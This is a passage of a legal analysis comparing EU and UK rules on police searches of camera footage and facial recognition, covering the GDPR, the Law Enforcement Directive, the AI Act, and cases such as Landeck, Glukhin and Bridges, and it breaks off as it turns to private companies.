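Police in the European Union need a legal basis to search camera footage, even if the search reveals little. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data as a separate right from private life, and makes no exception for data gathered in public places. A European judge therefore first asks whether someone processed personal data, which law allowed it, and whether it was proportionate, rather than whether a driver could reasonably expect privacy on the motorway.

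Three EU laws contain most of the detailed rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies. The Law Enforcement Directive covers police and other authorities when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The AI Act of 2024 adds rules for particular uses of AI, including facial recognition.

### Personal data in a public street

Under the GDPR, a recognisable face on a recording is personal data, and so is a number plate, because police can look up the registered keeper. "Processing" covers almost anything done with the data, so recording a street, keeping the recording and querying it are separate acts that each need a justification. These laws would cover the city of Norfolk's plate readers even if, as the city argues, they capture only isolated moments, though that argument would help to show that the intrusion was modest.

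Biometric data is a narrower category of personal data with stricter rules. The GDPR defines it as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms that person's unique identification. An ordinary photograph is not biometric data until software turns the face into a template. Footage can therefore move into the stricter category when police run facial recognition on it, but not when they type a search for a man in a green jacket.

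One recording can also fall under two laws in turn. The GDPR applies when a transport company films a platform, and if police copy the recording to investigate an assault, the directive governs what they do with it.

### Duties that apply before any search

A council, company or shop that films people must have one of six lawful bases for doing so. A council usually relies on a public task set out in law. A company usually relies on its legitimate interests, which it has to weigh against the interests of the people it films. Consent can rarely serve as the basis. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, advises that walking into an area with a camera sign does not count as agreeing to be filmed.

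Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. According to the preamble to the AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, national regulators have already used Article 9 to prohibit remote biometric identification outside policing.

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires those who collect data to state their purpose and not to use the data later in a way incompatible with that purpose. A council that installs cameras to count cars cannot simply decide to use them to check where its employees go. It can still give footage to police if a law allows it.

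Storage limits determine how far back anyone can search. The GDPR sets no fixed number of days, but under the Board's guidance on video, ordinary security footage should in most cases be deleted after a few days, and keeping it beyond 72 hours should have a better justification. Norfolk keeps its plate records for much longer, though the two are not fully comparable because the guidance is not binding and mostly concerns property protection, not police databases.

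An organisation must also assess the impact on people's rights before it systematically monitors a public area on a large scale. It has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and say how it will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before starting. The organisation writes the assessment itself and may already have bought the cameras, which weakens the safeguard.

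### The "strictly necessary" test for police

The Law Enforcement Directive sets similar duties for police, though each member state has to put them into its own law. Police may process ordinary personal data if a law provides for it and the processing is necessary for their work. Their systems must log each consultation of the data so that an auditor can establish when and why it happened and, as far as possible, who did it.

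Article 10 sets stricter rules for biometric data used to identify people. Police may process it only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has "manifestly made public".

In *Landeck*, the Court of Justice of the EU (2024) explained that even ordinary processing is unnecessary if police could reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively by less intrusive means. It added that, in this test, "strictly" means that a court must examine necessity with particular rigour, and "only" means that few cases will pass. If a shop assistant recognised the robber and gave police his name, a search of his face against every custody photograph would probably fail the test.

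The Court has applied the test to police databases in two Bulgarian cases. In 2023 it ruled against the systematic collection of fingerprints, photographs and DNA from everyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. A year later it ruled that police could not keep a convicted person's biometric data until death without periodically checking whether they still needed it. Both rulings affect facial recognition because it can only find people whose pictures police have collected and kept.

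The Board's guidelines on police facial recognition, finalised in 2023, reject the argument, familiar to American police, that someone who posts a photograph online also makes public the template that software can extract from it. The same reasoning applies even more clearly to someone who merely walks down a street. The guidelines also say that a national law which just repeats Article 10 is too vague to authorise facial recognition, so a legislature has to decide what police may use it for.

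### The AI Act's ban on live facial recognition

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions. The phrase covers live facial recognition and similar methods, such as recognising people by their walk. Publicly accessible spaces include private property open to the public, such as shopping centres.

Police may use live facial recognition only where it is strictly necessary for one of these aims:

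- to find particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify a suspect in one of the serious offences listed in an annex, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The annex includes murder, rape, kidnapping and "organised or armed robbery", but not burglary. The shop robbery in the earlier comparison of American state laws would therefore qualify if the man had a gun, but perhaps not if he acted alone and unarmed.

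Before police can use live facial recognition under the Act, the member state must pass a law that allows it and specifies the aims and offences for which police may use it. A country can permit fewer uses than the Act does, or none. Police must then complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database.

Each use also needs prior approval from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority must be satisfied, from "objective evidence or clear indications", that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must limit the time, area and people involved to what is strictly necessary. In an urgent case police may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Police may also register late in an urgent case, but they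 must complete the impact assessment before they start.

The Act lets police use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". A standing watchlist of several thousand wanted people seems unlikely to meet that condition, but a deployment outside a station to look for one suspected murderer could. The system would still scan the faces of everyone else who walks past, and the approving authority must consider the consequences for them.

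The ban applies to the use of these systems, not their sale, and systems used exclusively for national security fall outside the Act altogether. Officers can still use software to identify someone in front of them who refuses to give a name. The ban and the approval rules do not bind Denmark, and Ireland is also exempt for much police work. The definition of a live system includes short delays to prevent circumvention, so a delay of a few seconds does not make a system retrospective. The Act sets no minimum delay for a system to count as retrospective.

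### Retrospective searches and the exception for a first identification

Article 26(10), which covers retrospective facial recognition, is much more permissive. The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires police making a targeted search for a person suspected or convicted of an offence to request authorisation beforehand or "without undue delay and no later than 48 hours". It does not require an emergency, so police could routinely search first and request authorisation within two days.

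The approving body can be a court or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. Unlike Article 5, the provision does not expressly require the administrative authority to be independent. If the approving body refuses, police must stop using the system for that search and delete the linked personal data.

Police need no authorisation for "the initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception probably covers the most common use of the technology. A detective with a still of a robber can compare it with custody photographs, much as she could in Maryland or Washington. If she identifies him and then searches stored footage across the city for his face, she needs authorisation, so the provision restricts tracing a suspect's movements more than identifying him.

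Other limits apply even to the first identification. Police may not use retrospective facial recognition in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, the threat of an offence or a missing person. They must record each use in the police file and report on their use every year. They also cannot make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match.

A search for a green jacket and a white bag falls outside both Article 26(10) and most American face search laws. The Act defines biometric identification as comparing someone's biometric data with data stored in a database, and clothing is not biometric data. But the Law Enforcement Directive still applies in full, so police need a legal basis and must show that the search is necessary and proportionate. They might also have to meet the stricter test in Article 10, because the Court held in *Landeck* that this article also protects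 data that reveals religion or political opinions indirectly, through deduction or cross-referencing. Tracking the wearer to a mosque or a party office could well reveal such information.

### What applies now and what has been postponed

The ban on live facial recognition has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The approval rule for retrospective searches does not apply yet. It belongs to the chapter on "high-risk" systems, most of which the EU had planned to apply from 2 August 2026.

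The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes remote biometric identification. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The official reasons were delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. These are good reasons to give software makers more time, but they less clearly justify postponing a duty to ask a judge.

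Police may have even longer to comply, because systems already in service on the new date become subject to the rules only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A force that installs facial recognition in 2026 could therefore have more than three years before Article 26(10) applies to it.

The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive apply in the meantime and can be enough to make a search unlawful. In Austria, police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened an investigation into an innocent person. epicenter.works, the digital rights group that brought the complaint, reports in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* that the regulator ruled against the police, a ruling that did not require the person to be on trial.

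### How member states have legislated

Italy has tested the ban most publicly. In July 2026, while its parliament was considering a draft decree on facial recognition, a Commission spokesperson said the EU did not want AI used to monitor people's daily movements and called the rule "a clear ban". Government sources replied that Italy would continue to respect EU law, and a parliamentary committee postponed its vote, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). On 1 October, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk to basic rights* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the country had begun using the technology.

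The spokesperson's answer was too simple, because Article 5 expressly lets a member state authorise live facial recognition within its exceptions. Whether Italy is complying depends on which offences its rules cover, who approves each use and how narrowly they limit it.

Hungary, by contrast, let police use facial recognition for all petty offences in 2025, including attendance at a banned Pride march. Petty offences fall far below the AI Act's four-year threshold. Civil liberties groups argued that the law breached Article 5, but that depends on whether comparing stills from a march with a state database counts as real-time identification. If it does not, the ban does not apply, and Article 26(10) was not yet in force. The Law Enforcement Directive was already in force, and it is difficult to see how identifying someone for a petty offence at a peaceful march could meet its requirement of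 strict necessity.

France's 2023 law for the Paris Olympics let police and transport operators test video analytics that detected eight kinds of event, such as an abandoned bag, a fire or a sudden crowd movement, but banned the software from using facial recognition or any other biometric data. Ferguson drew a similar distinction when he called automatic alerts about unusual events the least intrusive use of video analytics.

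### Prokuratuur: who may approve access to location data

The Court of Justice has also developed rules on access to stored data. In *H.K. v Prokuratuur* (2021), Estonian investigators had obtained a woman's phone location records from her telephone company with a prosecutor's permission, and a court had sentenced her to two years in prison for offences that included theft. Estonia argued that the request covered only the dates of the crimes, but the Court answered that "even access to a limited quantity of traffic or location data" can reveal precise information about someone's private life, as Courthouse News reported.

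The US Supreme Court gave much the same answer five years later in *Chatrie*, when it refused to exempt two hours of phone data. But the European Court's ruling, unlike *Chatrie*, allows police to obtain such location data only to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security.

The Court also held that the Estonian prosecutor could not give permission. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the judgment, the reviewer must be a third party in relation to the authority that wants the data, and a prosecutor who directs the investigation is not. In a close American equivalent, *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected a warrant signed by the state attorney general, who was leading the murder investigation.

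In 2024 the Court confirmed that a judge reviewing a request for telephone records must be able to refuse or restrict access. The case, described in Agence Europe's *Judges must be entitled to refuse or restrict access to telephone records*, came from Italy and concerned the theft of two mobile phones.

### Landeck: data that police already hold

*Prokuratuur* rests on a law about the confidentiality of electronic communications, so it covers records that police get from telecoms companies but not footage on a police server. *Landeck*, decided in October 2024, is the more useful precedent for cameras because it applied the Law Enforcement Directive to police who were not requesting data from a company.

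Austrian officers had found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel and seized the recipient's phone. They tried and failed to unlock it, without permission from a prosecutor or a court. They did not document the attempts, and the man learned about them only during his court case. The offence carried a maximum of one year in prison.

The Court held that even a failed attempt was processing and so fell within the directive, rejecting the contrary argument of France, Ireland and Norway. It reasoned that if the law applied only to successful attempts, neither the police nor the phone's owner could know in advance whether it applied, and by the time an attempt had succeeded it might be too late to prevent a breach.

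The Court then held that access to a phone can seriously interfere with someone's rights, because the contents can reveal their habits, movements and relationships. Police must therefore obtain prior review from a court or an independent administrative body, although in a justified emergency the review can follow shortly afterwards. For a suspect's phone, "objective and sufficient evidence" must support a reasonable suspicion that the owner is involved in an offence. Police must also tell the person why access was authorised, once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation.

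The Court of Justice of the EU refused to restrict police access to data on a mobile phone to cases of serious crime. According to its press release, *Access by the police to data contained in a mobile telephone* (2024), such a restriction would "unduly limit" investigators and increase the risk of impunity. Oddly, police must be investigating a serious crime to get location records from a phone company, but not to read the whole phone. This is because the two cases interpret different laws, not because a phone's contents are less private.

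Although neither judgment concerned cameras, the Court framed prior review as a general requirement wherever access to personal data risks serious interference with someone's rights. A query that reconstructs a month of a person's movements from city cameras would reveal habits, relationships and regular destinations, the kind of information the Court relied on in *Landeck*. The argument for prior review of such a query is strong, but it is weaker for a single sighting of a number plate, which reveals very little.

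A single face search is the hardest case because it may produce only a name, yet it compares that face with the templates of everyone in the database, and Article 10 gives biometric data special protection. If a court found the interference serious, police would need prior review even for a first identification, because Article 26(10) applies "without prejudice to" the directive. The same reasoning would rule out a routine 48-hour delay, since the Court said in *Landeck* that later review cannot prevent excessive access, which is the purpose of prior review.

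National courts may be slower to accept this. The campaign group Fair Trials criticises German courts that have continued to let police unlock phones with a suspect's fingerprint under a general provision on taking fingerprints and photographs. It argues that these courts have badly misread *Landeck*.

### How close this comes to a warrant

All of these rules resemble a warrant to some degree, but they differ from an American one in who approves the search and what that person has to decide.

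| Rule | Who approves | What police must show | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US warrant | Neutral magistrate | Probable cause, and a particular description of what they will search | Search without a warrant if the need is compelling |
| Live facial recognition, Article 5 | Court or independent authority | Objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate for a permitted aim | Request approval within 24 hours |
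| Retrospective facial recognition, Article 26(10) | Court or administrative authority | Strict necessity for investigating a specific offence; no approval for a first identification | Request within 48 hours, emergency or not |
| Access to a suspect's phone, *Landeck* | Court or independent authority | Reasonable suspicion and proportionality | Review shortly afterwards |

European law often requires a lower or less exact level of suspicion than probable cause. "Reasonable suspicion" in *Landeck* seems closer to the American standard of the same name than to probable cause, though the Court also required objective and sufficient evidence, which narrows the gap with probable cause. Article 26(10) does not set a level of suspicion for the authority to apply.

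The European review is also stricter because it requires proportionality. The judge has to weigh the seriousness of the offence against the intrusion, and may have to refuse the search or narrow it. For example, the judge might let police query camera footage from the hour after a robbery but not from the following week. An American magistrate who finds probable cause for a theft normally has no reason to refuse a warrant just because the theft is minor.

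The Court requires less particularity in the written authorisation itself. In a Bulgarian case about phone taps, it accepted an authorisation without individual reasons because the judge had acted on a detailed application, as Agence Europe's *According to EU Court of Justice a decision authorising a phone tap* explains. The person tapped must still be able to work out the reasons by reading the two documents together. This approach could suit camera queries, because a good application would already contain most of the useful detail, but a judge who signs standard forms leaves little evidence of having considered each application.

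EU law also has no general equivalent of the American exclusionary rule. National law mostly decides whether a court may use unlawfully obtained evidence, though judges must disregard it in some cases where the defendant cannot effectively challenge it. People can complain to a regulator or sue for compensation, even if police never charge them.

*Prokuratuur* and *Landeck* amount to a warrant rule for phone data in the most important respect, because they require that someone outside the investigation be able to refuse access before police look at the data. The rule is likely to be extended to cameras, but it has not been so far.

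### Critics of the exceptions and critics of the limits

The Board and the EU's data protection supervisor asked in 2021 for a complete ban on automated recognition of people in public places. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to ban live recognition outright, but national governments insisted on exceptions for police. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asks in its subtitle whether the result was "much ado about nothing", while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the exceptions narrow.

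The Forum is closer to correct on live facial recognition, at least as the law is written. A list of serious offences, a national law and approval for each use are substantial obstacles, and they rule out routine scanning for shoplifters. The terrorism exception is vaguer, because a "foreseeable" threat could last for years in a capital city. To limit this exception, the approving authority would have to insist on evidence of a particular threat and approve use only for a short period.

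Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, identified a different gap. He warned that in an emergency, police might use systems still under test in regulatory "sandboxes", which are supervised trials of new products, without the usual impact assessment or registration, as Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act biometric surveillance* reported in 2024.

Critics have a better case against Article 26(10). Its exception covers the search that police probably make most often, its 48-hour period applies even when a search is not urgent, and the EU has postponed the whole provision. A police force can also avoid the ban on live use by waiting until the footage is clearly no longer live. It would lose the chance to stop someone on the spot, but could still find out who attended a demonstration if it could link the search to an offence.

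The opposite complaint is that the rules keep police from using a tool that works. This complaint is strongest in countries that have passed no law on live facial recognition. Police there cannot use it to look for a kidnapped child, even with a judge's approval, because the Act requires national legislation first. The list of offences also excludes some crimes that matter a great deal to victims, such as a series of burglaries by the same person. National legislatures can pass the missing law, but only the EU can change the list.

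The complaint is much less convincing for retrospective searches. A detective can identify an unknown robber without approval, and when she needs approval she can request it up to two days later. A stricter reading of *Landeck* would slow her down, since she would have to apply before most searches that reveal a lot about someone. But the Court allowed for emergencies and declined to limit access to serious crime cases, so she could still run a search for an ordinary theft if she persuaded a judge that it was proportionate.

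## The United Kingdom and the European Convention: clear law and proportionate use

The UK has left the European Union, so the AI Act does not bind its police, and recent EU judgments such as *Landeck* do not bind its courts. The UK kept most of the EU's duties on police data in its Data Protection Act 2018. It is also still a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 countries that is separate from the EU. People can enforce the Convention in British courts, and the main legal challenges to police facial recognition in Britain have relied on it.

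British police do not need a warrant to use live facial recognition. A force writes a policy and a senior officer approves each deployment. If someone sues, a court decides whether the policy was clear enough and whether the police acted proportionately.

### The test under Article 8

Article 8 of the Convention gives everyone a right to respect for private life. A public authority may interfere with that right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, such as public safety or the prevention of crime.

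An interference with private life is easy to show. The European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, has held since 2001 that events in a public street can engage private life once police make a systematic or permanent record of them. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), police had tracked a bombing suspect for about three months through a GPS receiver in an accomplice's car. The Court found an interference, as the US Supreme Court might have done on privacy grounds in *Jones*, but held that it was justified because the law was clear enough, the crimes were attempted murders, and the suspects had evaded other kinds of surveillance. No judge had approved the tracking in advance, but the Court thought review by the trial court was a sufficient safeguard because it considered GPS tracking less intrusive than tapping a phone.

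An interference is "in accordance with the law" only if it has a basis in national law that people can read and is precise enough for them to foresee roughly when police may act. Published police policies can help meet this requirement. The law may leave officers some discretion but must limit it, with tighter limits for more intrusive measures.

British courts then assess proportionality by asking whether the aim was important enough, whether the measure helped to achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure could have achieved it, and whether the benefit outweighed the harm to the people affected. None of this determines who must approve a search, which is the main difference between Article 8 and the American warrant rule.

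### Glukhin v. Russia

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin took the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom Russia was prosecuting for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner saying that Kotov faced up to five years in prison. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel, collected footage from metro cameras, and arrested Glukhin in the metro a week after the protest. He said officers told him facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then less than 300 euros, for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

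Russian law did not require police to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin could not prove that they had used it on him. The Strasbourg court accepted in 2023 that they had, because police had identified him very quickly from an anonymous picture and the government did not expressly deny that they had used the technology. The judges assumed that police had used it twice, first on the Telegram pictures to identify him and then live in the metro to find him.

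The Court had strong doubts about Russia's law, which did not limit the situations in which police could use facial recognition, the people they could look for or the purposes. But it decided the case on whether using the technology was necessary. It called facial recognition highly intrusive and said that live use requires the highest level of justification. Glukhin had committed a minor offence while expressing a political opinion, and had endangered nobody. The Court unanimously found violations of Article 8 and of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. Russia had left the Convention system by then, but the Court could still judge events from before its departure.

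These facts are so one-sided that the case gives little guidance on using facial recognition to investigate a robbery or find a missing child. It is most useful for challenging laws like Hungary's, which let police use facial recognition for petty offences at a banned march. The Court also did not say that a judge must approve the use of facial recognition in advance.

### Bridges and the two missing rules

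Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near two deployments of live facial recognition in Cardiff, one in a busy shopping street just before Christmas 2017 and the other at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. South Wales Police used a system called AFR Locate, which could scan up to 50 faces a second. Police scanned around 500,000 faces with it in 2017 and 2018. An officer checked each possible match before police stopped anyone. The system almost immediately deleted the templates of people who did not match, but the force kept the ordinary video for up to 31 days.

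The watchlist for the shopping street had 919 people on it: one suspected of a serious crime, 382 wanted on warrants and 536 suspected of other offences. Bridges was not on it. He lost in the High Court in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*.

The appeal judges found that the force's rules gave individual officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could be set up, so the interference was not in accordance with the law. For watchlists, the documents listed suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people, but also "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The documents had no real criteria for camera locations. The judges did not find that officers had abused this discretion. They also left in place the High Court's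 ruling that the police's general common law powers were enough, so police could fix the problem by rewriting their own policy, without waiting for Parliament.

Bridges lost on proportionality. His lawyers argued that the court should count the effect on everyone whose face police had scanned. The judges replied that the effect on each person was negligible and did not increase because many people were scanned. It was "not a question of simple multiplication", they said. Judge Sentelle had argued similarly about GPS tracking, saying that an infinite number of zeros still add up to zero. The argument is stronger here, because Sentelle was adding up many observations of one man, while the Cardiff system deleted its data on passers-by and built no history of any of them. Even so, a court that weighs only the effect on one person will rarely find a mass scan disproportionate, however many people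 it covers.

The force's data protection impact assessment, required under a rule that Britain retained from EU law, was also defective. The force had assumed that the system did not infringe Article 8. Because the system did infringe it, the force had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or the measures needed to address them.

The last successful ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Some evidence suggested that facial recognition software could make more mistakes with women and with people from ethnic minorities. South Wales Police breached the duty by never checking whether its own software did, though the judges stressed that nobody had shown the software to be biased. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data for commercial reasons, which the judges found understandable,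 but they held that a police force cannot delegate this duty to its supplier. The force pointed out that an officer reviewed every match, but the judges did not think that was enough, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

London's Metropolitan Police adopted its current policy on live facial recognition in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged it. In February 2024, Thompson was walking near London Bridge when the software matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints.

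Both claimants accepted that police have the power to use live facial recognition. They argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where, why and against whom to use it, and that in practice it allowed cameras across large parts of London. Two judges dismissed the claim in April 2026.

Under the policy, police may use the technology in only three situations:

- at crime hotspots, or places where missing people are likely to be;
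- to protect major events and critical infrastructure;
- where specific intelligence suggests that someone they are looking for will be at a particular place.

The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires a senior officer to authorise each deployment after assessing its proportionality, including whether it might deter people from lawful protest. The judges thought these limits together cured the defects that the Court of Appeal had found in *Bridges*.

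The claimants' best point was that officers could rely on "operational experience" to designate a crime hotspot. The court took this to mean the force's collective experience, applied alongside crime data, which it called "a far cry" from an officer's hunch. It was alluding to *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom*, the 2010 case in which the Strasbourg court ruled against a power to stop and search people without suspicion. That power also required a senior officer's authorisation, but police had renewed the authorisation for the whole of London for years. A senior officer's authorisation therefore does not satisfy Article 8 if it applies everywhere all the time. The 2026 judges did not find this problem in the policy, because many busy places in London are not crime hotspots and it does not treat the number of passers-by as a reason to deploy.

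The court also rejected the argument that the technology has become materially more intrusive since *Bridges*. That is fair for any single scan, because the system still deletes the data of people who do not match, but it is less obvious for the programme as a whole. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), a submission from the civil liberties group, points out that the Metropolitan Police doubled its deployments in a year and put up fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. In June 2026 the force announced that it would extend its use of the technology further. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, said policing would fail "if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals through technology", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

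The judges did not decide whether the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty, because the claimants argued neither point. They also refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered, because they were assessing the rules and not the technology's reach or effectiveness. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also thinks the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. A better claim might start with proportionality and *Glukhin*, though it would have to overcome what the Court of Appeal said about multiplication. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported on the day of the judgment that an appeal would follow.

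### Searches of custody and passport photographs

Both *Bridges* and the London case concerned live cameras, but British police search stored photographs far more often. In Britain, the detective in the earlier comparison of American states could check a still of the shop robber against the custody photographs in the Police National Database without approval from anyone outside the police. Forces ran roughly 250,000 such searches in 2024.

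Many of the people in those photographs were never convicted of anything. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police could not lawfully keep custody pictures of two such people, one of them arrested at age 12, under a policy that made little distinction between people with and without convictions. The government responded in 2017 mainly by letting people without convictions ask for deletion, but few do. In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the Strasbourg court ruled that police could not keep a drink-driver's photograph indefinitely without considering the seriousness of the offence or offering a real possibility of review. The court took into account that police could apply facial recognition to the picture.

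Police have also begun to search custody photographs while on the street. In a Metropolitan Police pilot in November 2026, about 100 officers could photograph someone with a phone and compare the picture with around a million custody images, according to CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. Officers must explain what they are doing but do not need the person's consent.

Passport photographs raise a different problem, because people gave them to the government in order to travel. According to figures campaign groups published in 2025, police searches of the passport database rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023. Police search custody photographs far more often, but each passport search compares a suspect's face with those of tens of millions of people, most of whom police have never arrested. The intrusion on each person is slight, and a British court that followed *Bridges*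 would not multiply it by the number of people affected. The stronger objection is that the law is not clear enough, since few people who apply for a passport could foresee that police would search their photographs for suspects.

### The plan for a statute

On 4 December 2025, the government opened a consultation on a new legal framework. According to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* (2025), the questions included when a senior officer or an independent body should authorise the use of facial recognition, and when police should be able to search passport and immigration records. The plan covers England and Wales. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* notes that it does not extend to Scotland or Northern Ireland.

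Hardly anyone defended the existing patchwork of rules. Big Brother Watch complained in its *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that facial recognition had spread without any specific legislation. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, who is no opponent of police powers, agreed in his *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that the current rules give neither the police nor the public enough confidence. The ICO, which regulates data protection, supported responsible use in the *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) and wanted existing data protection law to stay at the centre of any new scheme.

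On 4 November 2026 the government said it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a single oversight body to replace several existing ones. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published the same day, adds that the law will require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that officers use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. The government also promises a statutory code of practice, compulsory independent testing for bias, and a separate code for businesses. If a force breaks the rules, the new body could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology.

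The requirement about wanted people may be easy to meet in a large city, where some wanted person could be in almost any busy area. How strict it is will depend largely on whether the law requires evidence about a particular person or only about the neighbourhood. The Metropolitan Police policy already treats these as separate grounds and allows both.

William Webster, the independent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees some of this field, welcomed the plan but raised questions it leaves open in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, what would go in the statute and what in the code, and whether the new body would have enough money. The division between statute and code matters because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend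 an act.

The government intends to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Ministers had not yet introduced the bill when Webster made his statement on 17 November. A week later, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including its possible biases (*New inquiry*, 2026).

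The framework will also cover "similar technologies", so it could apply to searches that most American face laws miss. The legal reform charity JUSTICE (2026) proposed covering any tool that public bodies use to identify, classify, match, monitor or profile people for law enforcement. That definition would include a typed search for a man in a green jacket. Webster wants Parliament to be able to add new technologies later, and mentioned video analytics in particular.

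### Who should approve the use

The November announcement does not mention approval by a judge. One argument for leaving the decision with senior officers is that they know which areas have a robbery problem and which suspects are dangerous. The High Court thought the public would expect the police to use that knowledge. Police can also act faster if they do not need outside approval, and they already authorise comparable work themselves. A superintendent can approve covert surveillance of a suspect in public places, so it seems odd to require a judge's approval for a marked van with signs around it. The European Court of Human Rights also accepted GPS tracking without a judge's approval in *Uzun*.

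Volume is another practical objection. A judge could not seriously consider 250,000 searches of custody photographs a year, or every name on a watchlist of several thousand.

Internal approval is a weak check because the officer who weighs the intrusion works for the organisation that wants the result. In Cardiff, the force wrote its own impact assessment and got the basic legal question wrong. Nobody corrected it until Bridges sued, and passers-by have little reason to sue when the software scans their faces and then deletes the data. Liberty therefore wants independent authorisation and a closed list of purposes, on the model of the AI Act. British law has a closer precedent. Since 2019, police who want someone's phone records have normally had to apply to an independent office staffed by officials rather than judges. The office handles roughly 200,000 applications a year, and police can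 approve urgent requests themselves. So although a large number of searches is a reason to avoid using judges, it does not justify leaving every decision to the police.

The case law of the European Court of Human Rights gives mixed support for requiring warrants. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about the bulk interception of messages, the Court required a body independent of the government to authorise the interception before it began. When analysts then searched the results using a named person's details, the Court required only internal approval, provided that a separate person checked the justification and kept a record. If that is enough for private messages, Article 8 probably does not require a judge to approve each search of street footage, although *Glukhin* suggests that live facial recognition needs especially strong justification.

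Outside approval would not have helped Thompson, because the software mistook him for his brother, who was on the watchlist. But an outsider who read the Cardiff documents would very likely have asked who the "persons where intelligence is required" were.

Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposes a sensible compromise in which searches of databases that the police do not own need higher levels of authorisation as the risk rises. A comparison with custody photographs is quick and fairly limited, and an independent official could inspect a sample afterwards. But the few hundred passport searches a year are rare enough for someone outside the police to approve each one, and they involve people who have given the police no reason to look at them.

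## Rules for shops, landlords and companies that run or supply cameras

A warrant rule for police camera searches would leave a large gap unless other laws restrict what companies do. The Fourth Amendment binds only the government and people acting for it. Police could still ask for private footage, buy access to private databases, or accept a name from a shop or other company that ran the search itself.

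Those laws set very different standards. Illinois requires written consent before a company scans a face, while the US Federal Trade Commission asks whether the scanning unfairly harms consumers. Australia lets a shop scan everyone who enters if it has strong enough reasons.

### When a company acts for the police

The Supreme Court held in 1921 that the Fourth Amendment does not cover searches that private people carry out on their own initiative. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Court ruled that the agents could look again at what the employees had already seen, and treated anything more the agents did as the government's own conduct.

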